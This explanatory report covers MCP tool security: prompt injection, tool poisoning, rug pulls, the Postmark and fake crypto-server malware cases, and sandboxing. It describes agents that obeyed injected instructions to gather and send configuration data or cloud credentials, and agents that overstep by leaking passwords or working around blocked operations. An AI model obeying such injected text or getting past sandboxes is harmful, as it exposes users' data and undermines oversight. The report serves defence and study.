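# Sandboxes, tool permissions and verifiable MCP server registries for AI agents

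## How agents use third-party tools, and how those tools can do harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, what to do next, and other software carries out those decisions. The model itself only produces text. To read a calendar, query a database or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions it can call by name and which return their results as text. Developers used to connect each tool to each application by hand. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools, so that a tool written once works in any application that supports the protocol.

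Developers adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) quickly. The project's own release post for the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. It also cites an analysis of 177,436 tools created up to February 2026, in which the share of usage involving tools that change something, rather than only read it, grew from 27% to 65%. Many of these tools come from people the user has never heard of.

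### One tool call from start to finish

MCP divides the work among a host, servers and clients. The host is the application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. These boundaries depend on the host enforcing them correctly.

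Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, illustrates a tool call with a weather service. The client first sends the server a "tools/list" request. The server returns its catalogue, which here lists one tool, with a name ("get_weather"), a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments. The only argument here is a city name or zip code. The host shows the model the catalogue and the user's question. If the user has asked about New York, the model picks the weather tool and fills in the location, and the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and the argument. The server runs the tool and returns the weather as a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy). The client passes the text to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

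The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the handshake between client and server that older accounts describe, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities.

This exchange could be dangerous even though it looks harmless, because the model chose the tool by reading a description that the server's author wrote. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not validate this free text and that it is invisible to most monitoring systems. The result of the call is also text from the server, and the model reads it in the same input where it looks for instructions.

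### Local and remote servers

What else a server can do depends on where it runs. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine, usually after the user has fetched a package from a public repository such as npm or PyPI with a single command. MCP's documentation, which Canale and Soulis quote, warns that such a server "runs with your user account permissions", so it can read any file the user can, including saved passwords and keys, and open network connections. It can do all this without the model, because its code can run during installation and at every start.

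*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes how people believe they are connecting an agent to Slack when they are running a stranger's code with their own credentials. The paper, whose authors work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, found that as of November 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts by default ran local servers without a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and system functions that a program can reach.

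A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the host reaches it over the web, so it cannot browse the user's disk by itself. It receives the arguments that the agent sends and can access any accounts the user has opened to it. The user never sees its code, and the operator can change that code between two calls without altering any file on the user's computer. The separation between the server and the user's computer can also fail. Errico and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a connecting package with more than 437,000 downloads, through which a malicious server could run commands on the computer that connected to it.

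### Three adversaries

Errico and colleagues sort the threats by who causes the harm. One source is an outsider who uses *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in data that an agent reads and may follow. The outsider has no access to the agent or its settings and needs only somewhere to write, such as a support ticket, a calendar event or a shared document. For example, a customer's support ticket might ask the agent to collect the company's logs and upload them to an outside address. The attack can work even when none of the servers involved is malicious, because the ticket and the user's real request both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has the authority to give orders.

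Someone who supplies a malicious server has more options, starting with the server's code. *Tool poisoning* is prompt injection placed in a tool's own description. For example, a description might tell the model to read the user's cloud credentials before each use, supposedly to verify permissions. Many hosts did not display descriptions by default when Errico and colleagues wrote, so the user would have had no occasion to notice. A *rug pull* is a change that makes a tool harmful after users have come to trust it. For example, a server that has sent email correctly for months might start copying every message to its author, as an unofficial server for the email service Postmark did in September 2025. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server's list of tools may change over time, and the server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices. The specification's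 tools page does not require the user to approve a tool again after its description changes.

The supplier can also put instructions in a tool's reply. To test this, Errico and colleagues built a remote server with a useful tool that returned software documentation and another for submitting feedback. The feedback tool's reply contained instructions to gather configuration details from the agent's environment and send them in a second call. "Multiple commercial AI agents" complied. The paper does not identify the agents or give a success rate, so the test shows that the attack could work in late 2025 but provides little evidence about how often it works or how current models would respond.

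The remaining adversary is the agent when it oversteps while trying to help, although "adversary" is a slightly odd word because nobody intends any damage. The agent may print a password while debugging, or look for a way around a blocked operation. Errico and colleagues distinguish this from a software bug, where the program contradicts its own logic, and from a misconfiguration, where someone has granted access by mistake. Here each call is well formed and within the rules, but the sequence of calls causes harm. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, classify such failures under safety and reserve "security" for attacks. They concede that the two overlap under MCP, where a model can send private data to a public log just by guessing a parameter wrongly.

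The classic remedy is *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its job needs. For example, an agent that summarises proposed code changes gets a tool for reading them but none for deleting files. This limits a hijacked agent as much as an overeager one, because an injected instruction can only make the agent use tools it already has. Practice fell short of this in 2025. Errico and colleagues report that the official server for the code-hosting site GitHub exposed more than 90 tools, including tools for deletion, and that most hosts gave users no easy way to switch on a safe subset. Almost all hosts also automatically enabled any new tools a server added.

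### The lethal trifecta

Most of these attacks aim at *exfiltration*, sending data to someone who is not entitled to it, such as when an agent emails a customer list to an attacker. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an agent is open to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If no untrusted content reaches the model, the attacker cannot give it instructions, and if the agent cannot communicate externally, it cannot send the data out.

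MCP makes it easy to assemble the combination by accident. Errico and colleagues imagine a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, an issue tracker, an email account and the customer support system, each for a sensible reason. An attacker who can write a support ticket can then try to make the agent email out the warehouse's contents, without ever having had access to the warehouse. A review of any one server would miss this, because the danger comes from connecting the servers to the same agent. The trifecta describes only an agent that someone has tricked. A hostile local server with the user's full rights can read files and send them off without involving a model.

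How to break the trifecta is disputed. In his blog posts collected as *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that the only reliable way is to remove one of the three parts, and that the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, because it restricts outgoing network requests with fixed rules. It does not try to stop injected instructions from reaching the model.

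The alternative is to make the agent resist injected instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, where software screens the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. That is a strong result, and far from the compliance that Errico and colleagues saw a year earlier, though 72 scenarios are a small sample of what a persistent attacker could write. Willison still asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such screen would catch a routine-looking setup instruction that makes the agent install a malicious package, and he has long argued that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

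### What the specification requires

In MCP's rules, MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The table lists the main rules on tools and local servers from the July 2026 tools page and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guidance.

| Who acts | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | MUST |
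| Server | Accept only access tokens issued for that server | MUST |
| Client | Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| Client | Before a one-click local installation, show the exact command and get the user's approval | MUST |
| Client | Run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges | SHOULD |
| Host application | Keep a human in the loop who can refuse tool calls | SHOULD |
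| Client | Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | SHOULD |
| Client | Log tool use for audit | SHOULD |

Several of the mandatory requirements apply to the server, and a malicious server will ignore them. The measures that would contain it, most importantly the sandbox, are only recommendations for the client. The rule on annotations is stricter for good reason. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) explain in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that annotations are a server's own account of whether its tools are read-only or destructive, so a dishonest server author can label a destructive tool harmless.

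The sources do not quite agree on human approval. The general principles in a draft of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) text state that hosts "must", in lower case, get explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Gaire and colleagues call human approval the primary defence against agents' misdeeds, and often the only one. It may be a poor one. In a study that Anthropic published with its injection results, 1,053 paid developers worked through a session in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. The gap is very wide, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and paid testers may take less care than people guarding their own files.

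The July revision did tighten authorization, the process by which a user lets a client act on an account. A client must now check the issuer's identity whenever an authorization response includes it, and must not reuse credentials with a different issuer. These rules protect logins but don't address poisoned descriptions. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

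### Four aims and two open problems

For those developers and operators, Errico and colleagues propose four aims:

- Unvetted code does not run outside a sandbox.
- Agents use tools only within the scope that someone has authorised.
- Attempts to exfiltrate data are detectable.
- Logs record what agents do, so that others can audit it.

To meet these aims, the paper recommends isolating servers in containers, giving each user a separate login, scanning the data that passes between agents and tools, and approving fixed versions of servers in a private catalogue. All tool calls would pass through a gateway, which would apply these controls in one place. The paper argues for this design but does not measure how well it works, so the aims are best treated as a standard for judging real systems. The third aim is also weaker than it may look, because detecting a leak does not necessarily stop it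 and an audit log is useful mainly afterwards.

Two open research problems concern trust in tools and in what agents do with them. The first is how to make a registry verifiable. A registry is a catalogue where developers publish servers and users find them. Publishers on the official registry must prove that they control a GitHub repository or a domain, but nobody reviews their code. Users therefore have no cryptographic assurance that the program they run matches source code that someone has inspected. The second problem is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. This is hard to do for an agent because it chooses its steps as it runs and its tools may change.

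## A mail server that copied out email, and trading tools that installed malware

Two thefts came from MCP servers that people had installed on trust. In the Postmark rug pull of September 2025, an unofficial mail server began sending out copies of every message it handled. In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported that fake servers for cryptocurrency traders were installing malware that stole passwords and wallets. Neither attack involved tricking the language model, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have protected users.

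### The Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send automatic email, such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, kept the code for an official MCP server on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the server had only four tools, which sent an email, sent an email from a template, listed the templates and read delivery statistics. ActiveCampaign had not published the server on npm, but another developer copied the code and published it there as "postmark-mcp".

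The copy worked properly at first, and its developer had a GitHub profile full of ordinary projects. Then version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. The security firm Koi, whose software had flagged the change, reported it on 25 September and called the copy the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Koi counts fifteen clean versions of the server and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean versions appeared within about two days, so people had trusted the server only briefly. That fits a planned theft better than Koi's suggestion that an honest developer might have run into money trouble or given in to temptation.

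The scale is uncertain too. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. Both figures can be right if the package was available for little more than a week, but not if it was downloaded at that rate for much longer. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi presents this total as a guess, and it should be treated as one, because one organisation can download a package many times and nobody counted the emails.

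Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed went on leaking email. On 26 September OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software, added the entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package, that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its own service remained secure. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

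### The trading servers

Apiiro published its findings on 26 November 2026. The attackers had put two MCP servers on GitHub that looked like tools for users of Lighter and Aster, crypto exchanges where trading earns points that count toward free tokens. The servers offered to look up a wallet's trading volume, its points and whether it qualified for the tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to find one of the servers, copy its repository and point an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline at it. Starting the server also started a hidden task. In Apiiro's test on Windows, this task fetched an encrypted payload after about 18 seconds, and the malware launched before the agent had called any tools.

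One part of the malware was a credential stealer named Beretta, which targeted about 200 browsers, crypto wallets and other applications, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The other part hijacked the clipboard. When a user copied a crypto address to make a payment, it replaced the address with one of 23 that the attackers controlled, so the user could send them the money without noticing.

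Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900, at 16 November prices, since the first payments in February. Apiiro left out transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The Hacker News cautions that the sum is money received at the addresses, not victims' losses, and that Apiiro published no victim count. Real losses could well be higher, since the sum excludes anything the attackers took directly with stolen keys. Apiiro found signs of such theft in three other wallets, which were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees.

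The sum also covers the whole operation, of which the MCP servers were a small part. According to ThreatRoundup, the operation had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it, including trading bots, wallet tools and apps that display fake balances. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later. The security company Island uncovered a much larger campaign, which peaked in April 2026, in which more than 800 GitHub repositories posed as MCP servers or as "skills" (add-on capabilities for agents).

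The attackers made their repositories look popular and active. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. Apiiro also ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly make, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. Stars, recent activity and search ranking are the usual shortcuts for judging an unfamiliar project, and all three would have been misleading here. Security tools that scan npm and PyPI could not detect the malware either, because the attackers published nothing there.

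### What each control would have done

Limiting each server to the access its job required would have blocked most of the trading attack but not the Postmark theft. The Postmark server had to read each outgoing message and pass it to Postmark, and the theft needed no other access. A tool that looks up trading points needs little more than a wallet's address and a connection to the exchange, but the attack also required downloading a program from an unrelated machine, reading saved passwords and altering the clipboard.

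The table compares six common controls. The verdicts are inferences from how the attacks worked, since neither incident was a trial of these defences.

| Control | Postmark server | Trading servers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |
| Sandbox | Would not have stopped the copying | Would have stopped the credential theft, if it closed off the user's files |
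| Network allowlist | Would not have helped | Would have stopped the attack by blocking the download |
| Version pinning | Would have protected only users who pinned a clean version | Would not have helped |
| Code review | Would have stopped it, if repeated for the update | Would probably have stopped it, if done before the first start |
| Signature | Would have stopped it, if users had insisted on Postmark's own | Would have stopped it, if users had insisted on the exchange's own |

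An approval prompt shows the user what the agent is about to send to a tool. The Postmark server added the extra recipient after receiving the call, so a prompt would have shown the correct recipient, subject and text, and even a careful user would have had no reason to refuse. The trading malware started before there was a tool call to approve. The MCP rules require a client to show the exact command before a one-click local installation, but these users set up the servers by hand. Such a prompt would also have shown them only that they were about to start the program they had chosen.

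A sandbox would not have stopped the Postmark server from copying out email, because any sandbox that let it send email through Postmark would also have let it add a recipient. A sandbox would only have limited a broader attack, in which the developer also went after files on the user's computer. Koi's complaint that the server ran with "No sandbox. No containment." was still a fair criticism of MCP hosts at the time.

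The trading servers are a much better case for sandboxing. Errico and colleagues recommend containers with read-only file systems by default and no access to the host's credentials or environment variables. The malware might still have run in such a container, but it would not have been able to reach the user's browser passwords or wallet files. The sandbox would also have needed to restrict access to the clipboard, or the malware could have kept swapping addresses there.

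A network allowlist would not have stopped the stolen copies, because they went out through Postmark, which the Postmark server needed to contact to do its job. To catch them, a filter would have had to check each email's recipients after the server had prepared it. A gateway between the agent and the server would have missed them, because the message had not yet been altered when it passed through.

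For the trading servers, an allowlist containing only the exchange and the sources of the server's ordinary software components would have blocked the download of both the stealer and the clipboard program. The operating system or container would have had to enforce the list on the server itself, since a filter on the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to inspect. If the attackers had instead packed all the malware into the repository, an allowlist could have stopped the stealer from sending passwords out, but not the clipboard program from redirecting payments. That program needs no connection of its own, because the victim sends the money.

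Errico and colleagues note that running the latest version of a server was common practice, which is how the malicious update reached existing users. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier would have avoided it. But by the dates in The Hacker News, a clean version was the newest for only about two days. Anyone who discovered the package on 18 September and pinned the current version would have kept using the malicious one.

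Pinning would not have helped with the trading servers, which were malicious when the user first copied them. A copied repository is already close to a pinned version, since it normally stays the same until the user updates it. Pinning the code also doesn't prevent changes to the program it downloads at startup.

The malicious line in the Postmark server was easy to read because, as Semgrep points out, the developer had not disguised it. A reviewer comparing version 1.0.16 with its predecessor would have seen a new, unexplained email address. Koi claims that "no traditional security tool" would have flagged the change, but it sells a competing product. The claim may be true of scanners that look for known malware, because adding a BCC is normal for an email program, but it doesn't cover human review.

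The review would have caught the theft only if it had covered the npm package itself, in a version that contained the malicious line. The code in the official GitHub repository was clean, and someone who inspected it could easily have assumed that the npm package contained the same code. Someone who approved an early version of the package and never checked later ones would also have missed the theft. Errico and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations pin each approved version and repeat the full review before allowing an update. Under that policy, a reviewer would have had a chance to catch the malicious line before it reached any user.

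Reviewing the trading servers was harder because the payload was encrypted and came from elsewhere. Someone reading the repository could not have learned everything the malware would do, but they could have noticed that a tool for checking points started a hidden task and fetched a program it did not need. That is reason enough not to run it. ThreatRoundup advises users to read the code that runs at startup and to be suspicious of large binary files in a Python project. This advice is sensible for programmers but of little use to traders who cannot read Python.

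A digital signature lets a user check who signed a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. If users had accepted only packages signed by Postmark, they would have rejected the fake one, since Postmark had published no MCP server on npm. A valid signature from the package's actual developer would not have protected them, because that developer was the one stealing the email. The check works only if users know whose signature to expect. Semgrep says that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

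The same holds for the trading servers. Requiring a signature from Lighter or Aster would have kept a user from installing the fakes, but accepting any valid signature might not have. A trusted publisher's name isn't enough either if someone has compromised the publisher. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised release of an npm package that stole cloud credentials and spread to other package repositories. The release had valid npm provenance, which is meant to show who built a package and from what source.

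## Anthropic's sandbox runtime and what a sandbox can contain

The fake trading servers could reach saved passwords because a local MCP server normally runs with all of the user's rights. In October 2025 Anthropic released a free tool, the sandbox runtime, that removes many of those rights. The company had built it for its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the source so that other developers could inspect and reuse it. Anthropic's announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, lists MCP servers among the programs the tool can restrict. Anthropic still labels the tool a beta research preview.

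To sandbox a server, the user puts the runtime's command, "srt", in front of the command that normally starts the server. The host then launches the runtime, which sets up the restrictions and starts the server under them. Tool calls and results pass between host and server as before. Because the operating system enforces the restrictions, they don't depend on the server's author being honest or on the language model making good decisions.

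### Rules on files

According to *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, the tool generates a profile on macOS for Seatbelt, the built-in sandboxing facility, and macOS checks the server's actions against that profile. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with its own restricted view of the machine. Any program the server starts inherits the same limits, so under the runtime the trading servers' hidden task could not have gained more access by launching separate malware.

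The server can read any file unless the settings forbid it, but it can write only where they permit it. A ban on writing to a path overrides a permission for it. Running a server in the sandbox with no other changes therefore stops it from altering documents, but it can still read the SSH keys that log the user in to other machines. In *Your MCP servers can read your SSH keys. Anthropic just fixed that*, Kew gives settings for one server that hide the SSH keys, make the project folder writable and allow access to two domains. The title slightly overstates the fix, because the keys are hidden only if the user adds a rule. A stricter policy forbids reading anything in the home directory except the project.

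Some files in a project act as instructions to other programs, such as the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically and the file that lists the project's MCP servers. The runtime blocks writes to these files at the top of the project, even if the user has made the folder writable. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it does not protect those in a repository that the program creates later. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises Linux users to review anything an unattended session has created.

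### The network proxy

The runtime also removes the server's direct access to the network. On Linux, it gives the server a separate network environment with no outside connection, so the server can reach the network only through a local channel to a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and makes connections for the server. On macOS, the server reaches the proxy through a port on the same machine.

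Suppose a server for GitHub needs to fetch a list of open issues. It requests a connection to GitHub's address through the proxy. The proxy opens the connection and relays the traffic only if that address is on the user's allowlist. A malicious server that doesn't use the proxy has no connection at all. The allowlist starts empty, so a newly wrapped server can't reach anything until the user adds a domain.

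The proxy allows or blocks traffic by hostname alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot distinguish a request for issues from an upload of stolen files. It also relies on the hostname the program supplies, and in some circumstances the traffic may go elsewhere. Organisations that need closer inspection can substitute a proxy that decrypts all traffic, but they must then install its certificate inside the sandbox and trust it with the contents of every connection. Allowing broad domains is particularly risky because data can leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company's engineers now think of an allowlist as a capability grant, since it permits every function available at each domain on it.

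A proxy can also keep secrets from the program it serves. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a prototype in which the proxy adds an API key to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. Claude Code's web version does something similar for Git. Its proxy attaches the real credential only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing code to the permitted branch. A program that never holds a key cannot copy it, although it can still misuse the access while running, as the fake Postmark server did.

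### Why each limit is weak alone

If a sandbox restricts only file access, a malicious server can still send out anything it can read. This includes the project it is supposed to work on, which any sensible file rule would let it read. Under the runtime's permissive default for reading, it also includes SSH keys.

Restricting only the network also fails, but less directly. A server with free access to the disk can change a file that another program will later run or take instructions from, such as the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The server's code then runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full network access.

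Claude Code nevertheless lets users switch off the file restrictions and keep the network ones, which suits those who care only about where commands connect. Anthropic recommends this only for workloads that the user trusts not to widen their own access, so an unfamiliar MCP server would not normally qualify. A downloaded project cannot switch off the file restrictions through its own settings.

### What Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out

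The sandbox in Claude Code is off by default and covers only the shell commands that Claude runs. Local MCP servers start outside it, with the user's full access. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has disabled that option.

The user can also contain the servers, either by wrapping each one separately or by starting the whole of Claude Code inside the runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Sandboxing all of Claude Code takes less work but gives every server the same access. Claude Code has to contact Anthropic, write to the project and update its own configuration, so a server that only looks up the weather gets those permissions too. Anthropic warns that a session able to write to certain configuration files could add MCP servers that run unsandboxed at the next launch, and it tells users to block those paths. Wrapping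 each server separately avoids this shared access, but someone has to work out what each server needs. A permission manifest is meant to list those needs.

The runtime works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows). On some recent Ubuntu systems, the user must first change a security policy that stops bubblewrap from working. On native Windows, Claude Code runs its commands unsandboxed, which matters because Apiiro watched the trading servers launch their malware on Windows. Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, a container or a virtual machine. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an engineering guide, mentions an alpha version for Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code continues without it by default, though a setting makes it exit instead.

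Other companies do cover Windows. According to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex enforces file and network limits on all three systems. Its sandbox can also wrap an MCP server. In October 2026 Microsoft released version 1.0 of MXC, a kit that lets developers declare which files, network connections, processes and parts of the user interface a program may use. *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (CodeReport Global, 2026) attributes the claims about enforcement to Microsoft. Built-in sandboxes have become normal since Errico and colleagues examined hosts in late 2025. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have one. As Claude Code shows, a built-in sandbox does not necessarily contain the MCP servers.

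### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic built the sandbox partly so that Claude Code would ask for permission less often. Usage data showed that people approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In the company's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because Claude could run commands inside the sandbox without asking.

Neither figure measures security directly. A 93% approval rate might be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic's study in which most developers let a clearly dangerous command through is much better evidence that approval prompts fail. The 84% is the share of interruptions avoided, not the share of attacks the sandbox would stop.

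A February 2026 exercise provides stronger evidence for sandboxing. A researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. This result contrasts with the 720 failed injection attempts that Anthropic published in August. The models may have improved in between, but the tests also differed. In the February exercise, the instruction came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey, so there was little to mark it as suspicious. A rule that hid the credentials file, or a proxy that refused the outside address, would have prevented the leak even if the model tried to follow the instruction.

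Willison makes the related argument that a sandbox protects people who run small or cheap models just as much as it protects users of the best models, even though small or cheap models make more mistakes and are easier to trick. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability.

### Stronger and weaker boundaries

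A host can choose among several kinds of sandbox, which differ mainly in how much of the user's system they share with the program inside. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles files, memory and network connections for every program. A flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape its sandbox.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Main cost | Use in 2026 |
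|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and the file system, subject to rules | Rules to maintain and a short delay at launch | Claude Code and Codex, for commands |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user mounts | Container software and more setup | Docker's catalogue of MCP servers |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The host's kernel, but behind a second kernel | Container start-up and slower system calls | Code that Claude runs in claude.ai |
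| Small virtual machine | The hardware and any mounted folders | Booting a separate operating system | Docker Sandboxes, Claude Cowork |
| WebAssembly | Only what the surrounding program passes in | Speed and compatibility | Willison's prototype |

Process sandboxes add the least overhead. Unsloth, a tool for running and training models, uses one on each operating system and reports that it adds 50 milliseconds to a tool call with bubblewrap on Linux, 110 with Seatbelt on macOS and 164 with MXC on Windows. The delay should matter even less for a local MCP server, because the host starts the server once and then sends it many calls.

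Host files that the user has not mounted "do not exist" inside a container, according to workmux's *Alternatives*. Forgetting a rule is therefore less dangerous than in Anthropic's runtime, where the server can read the user's SSH keys if the settings don't mention them. Mounting the whole home directory removes this advantage.

Docker's *MCP Security* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container, including those that are not malicious. It cites research that found command injection flaws in 43% of the servers examined. These flaws can let an outsider run commands through a server. Docker sells container products, but the advice is sound for any server whose code the user has not checked.

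A container still relies on the host's kernel. gVisor reduces that dependence by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai. That code runs on servers where it has no access to the user's disk and loses its files when the session ends.

A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it has its own kernel. In *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, Sekaran and Selajev use this difference to distinguish Docker's ordinary containers from its newer sandboxes for coding agents, which are *microVMs*, virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. Anthropic also ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation it offers. It chose one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because people who can't read shell commands can't be expected to judge them. Cowork's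 virtual machine can access only the folders the user has mounted, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so a failed start made the product unusable. Companies' security software also could not monitor what happened inside the machine. Anthropic later moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine but kept the code that Claude executes inside it. Its engineers say this had minimal effect on security.

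They also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine. Servers inside it were harder to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to connect to databases or other programs on the user's computer. Cowork now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to permit. Those are real engineering problems, but one of the strongest boundaries in a mainstream product now contains Claude's own code and not code written by strangers. A malicious server would have the same access to a user's computer as it had before Anthropic built the virtual machine.

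WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside a host program and can use only the functions the host provides. Few existing MCP servers could run in it unchanged, because they are written for an ordinary operating system. One of Willison's three prototypes avoids this problem by running Linux on a complete PC emulated in WebAssembly. The user needs only Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, and no container software, but emulating a whole processor is slow. The other two prototypes use Apple's container software and QEMU, an established machine emulator.

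A bug or a careless setting can make any of these boundaries fail. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records one such failure, a fault in the runtime's network restrictions that has since been patched.

### A container with an open network

A server in a container may still have internet access. Container software commonly allows all outbound connections unless the user restricts them, and Docker lists unrestricted network access among the weak defaults it finds in MCP setups. A server in such a container cannot read the user's wallet files, but it can send anything the agent gives it to any internet address and download new code, as the trading servers did.

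Someone therefore has to set the network policy separately. Anthropic's example container for Claude Code includes a firewall that blocks everything outside an allowlist. *npxc 0.3.0*, a small tool that runs servers from npm in containers, starts them with no network access and lets the user choose an allowlist or open access. That is a better default for unfamiliar code than open access, because a server that needs the network will fail visibly and its user will have to decide what to allow.

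### Remote servers

None of these boundaries affects the code of a remote MCP server, because a sandbox on the user's machine can restrict only the programs that run there. Once an agent has sent the text of a contract to a remote server, the server's operator can store it, sell it or pass it on.

The user can limit the data that reaches the server. If a sandbox keeps the agent from reading a file, the agent cannot include that file in a tool call. The user can also give the server a login that is read-only or opens only part of an account. A proxy can refuse to connect to the server at all. But if the server needs the contract to do its job, the user can only choose whether to trust the operator with it. The user faces the same choice with the company that runs the model because, as Anthropic points out, prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

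Trust in an operator can also go out of date, since the server may change after the user has approved it. Claude Code and Cowork can at least scan the server's replies for injected instructions before the model reads them. Anthropic prefers this to checking the logs later, because a leak caused by an injected instruction is logged as a successful, authorised call.

Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests testing those others first on fake data, in an environment where they can do little harm. Such a test can expose a server that is already malicious, but the Postmark package would have passed it on its first day, before it became malicious.

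## AgentBound and permission lists for MCP servers

Giving each server its own sandbox works only if someone knows what that server needs. AgentBound, a research system from two Swiss universities, lists those needs in a form that people can read and software can enforce. The idea comes from Android, where an app declares the permissions it wants and Android blocks everything else. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) call their system the first access control framework for MCP servers. They published the paper in July 2026 at FSE, a software engineering conference.

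With AgentBound, the developer of an MCP server ships it with a permission manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs. The server runs in a container that enforces the manifest and any narrower limits the user sets. The developer doesn't have to change the server's code.

### Eighteen permissions

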